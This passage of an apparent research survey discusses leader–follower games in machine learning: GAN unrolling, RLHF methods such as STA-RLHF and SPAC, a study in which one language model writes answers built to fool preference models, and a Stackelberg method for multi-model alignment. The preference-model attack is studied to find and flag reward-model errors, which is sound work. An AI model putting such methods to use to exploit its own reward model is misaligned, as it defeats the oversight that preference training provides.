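According to Zuo and colleagues, three papers from 2018 and 2019 found that unrolling does not necessarily improve GAN training. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the size of the discriminator, whose many weights make the unrolled gradient noisy, and argue that SALT avoids the problem because it unrolls only changes to the embeddings. Their explanation is plausible and would apply equally to a spam filter that unrolls a sender's edits to one message.

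### Leaders and followers among language models

Recent work on language models uses the leader–follower idea more loosely. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes several methods for training models on people's preferences between answers. In STA-RLHF, from 2024, the language model leads and the reward model that scores its answers follows, with one optimization nested inside the other. SPAC, also from 2024, keeps these roles but updates both models at the same speed, which makes it more practical when preference data are scarce.

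In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use two language models to search for mistakes in preference models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. One language model, the leader, answers a prompt. The other, the follower, reads the answer and writes an alternative on which five preference models disagree as much as possible. The leader tries to give answers that leave little room for disagreement. The game is zero-sum, apart from penalties that keep each language model close to its original version. The follower sees the leader's actual answer, not just the probability of each possible answer, so without those penalties the leader would gain nothing by randomizing.

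Formenti and colleagues avoid unrolling by letting the follower learn faster than the leader, so that its replies stay close to optimal and the leader can treat them as fixed. For a version of the game with finitely many prompts and answers, they prove that this procedure converges to the only equilibrium. With real language models, training was often unstable until they raised the follower's relative speed gradually.

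They tested the trained models on new prompts, with another language model standing in for human judges. Training raised the share of answer pairs that exceeded a fixed threshold of disagreement from 10.0% to 33.7%. The share that exceeded the threshold and also fooled the preference models rose from 4.4% to 9.6%, but the overall share that fooled them fell from 34.3% to 19.4%. Training produced fewer mistakes overall but more of the kind that disagreement can flag, which is useful only if people check the flagged pairs and ignore the rest.

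Formenti and colleagues also trained a follower against a fixed leader. It scored lower than the follower whose leader changed during training on all four overall measures of IFEval, a test of instruction following. This suggests that a changing leader keeps the follower from creating disagreement by ignoring the prompt. Separately, the stand-in judge preferred the leader's answers to those of a model trained for a Nash equilibrium 54.9% of the time. That model also had a different objective, so the result does not isolate the effect of the order of moves.

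The five preference models under attack stay fixed throughout, so the game does not train a classifier to withstand attacks. The experiments used small models, and Formenti and colleagues have not yet shown that correcting the mistakes they found makes a preference model more robust.

*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a Stackelberg game without an attacker to train language models. The leader is a simple algorithm that chooses practice instructions, and the followers are language models that answer them in pairs, grade one another and learn from the results. The leader more often picks instructions that recently produced answers of clearly different quality and were neither too easy nor too hard. Across 12 benchmarks, this method had the highest average score in each of three groups of models, up to 7.4% above the best competing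 training method.

The leader here reacts to past results and does not predict how the models will change in response to its choices. Hahn and colleagues describe the end point of training as one where neither side can improve given the other's behavior, which is a Nash equilibrium. The gains they report support choosing training material adaptively but provide little evidence about the value of commitment.
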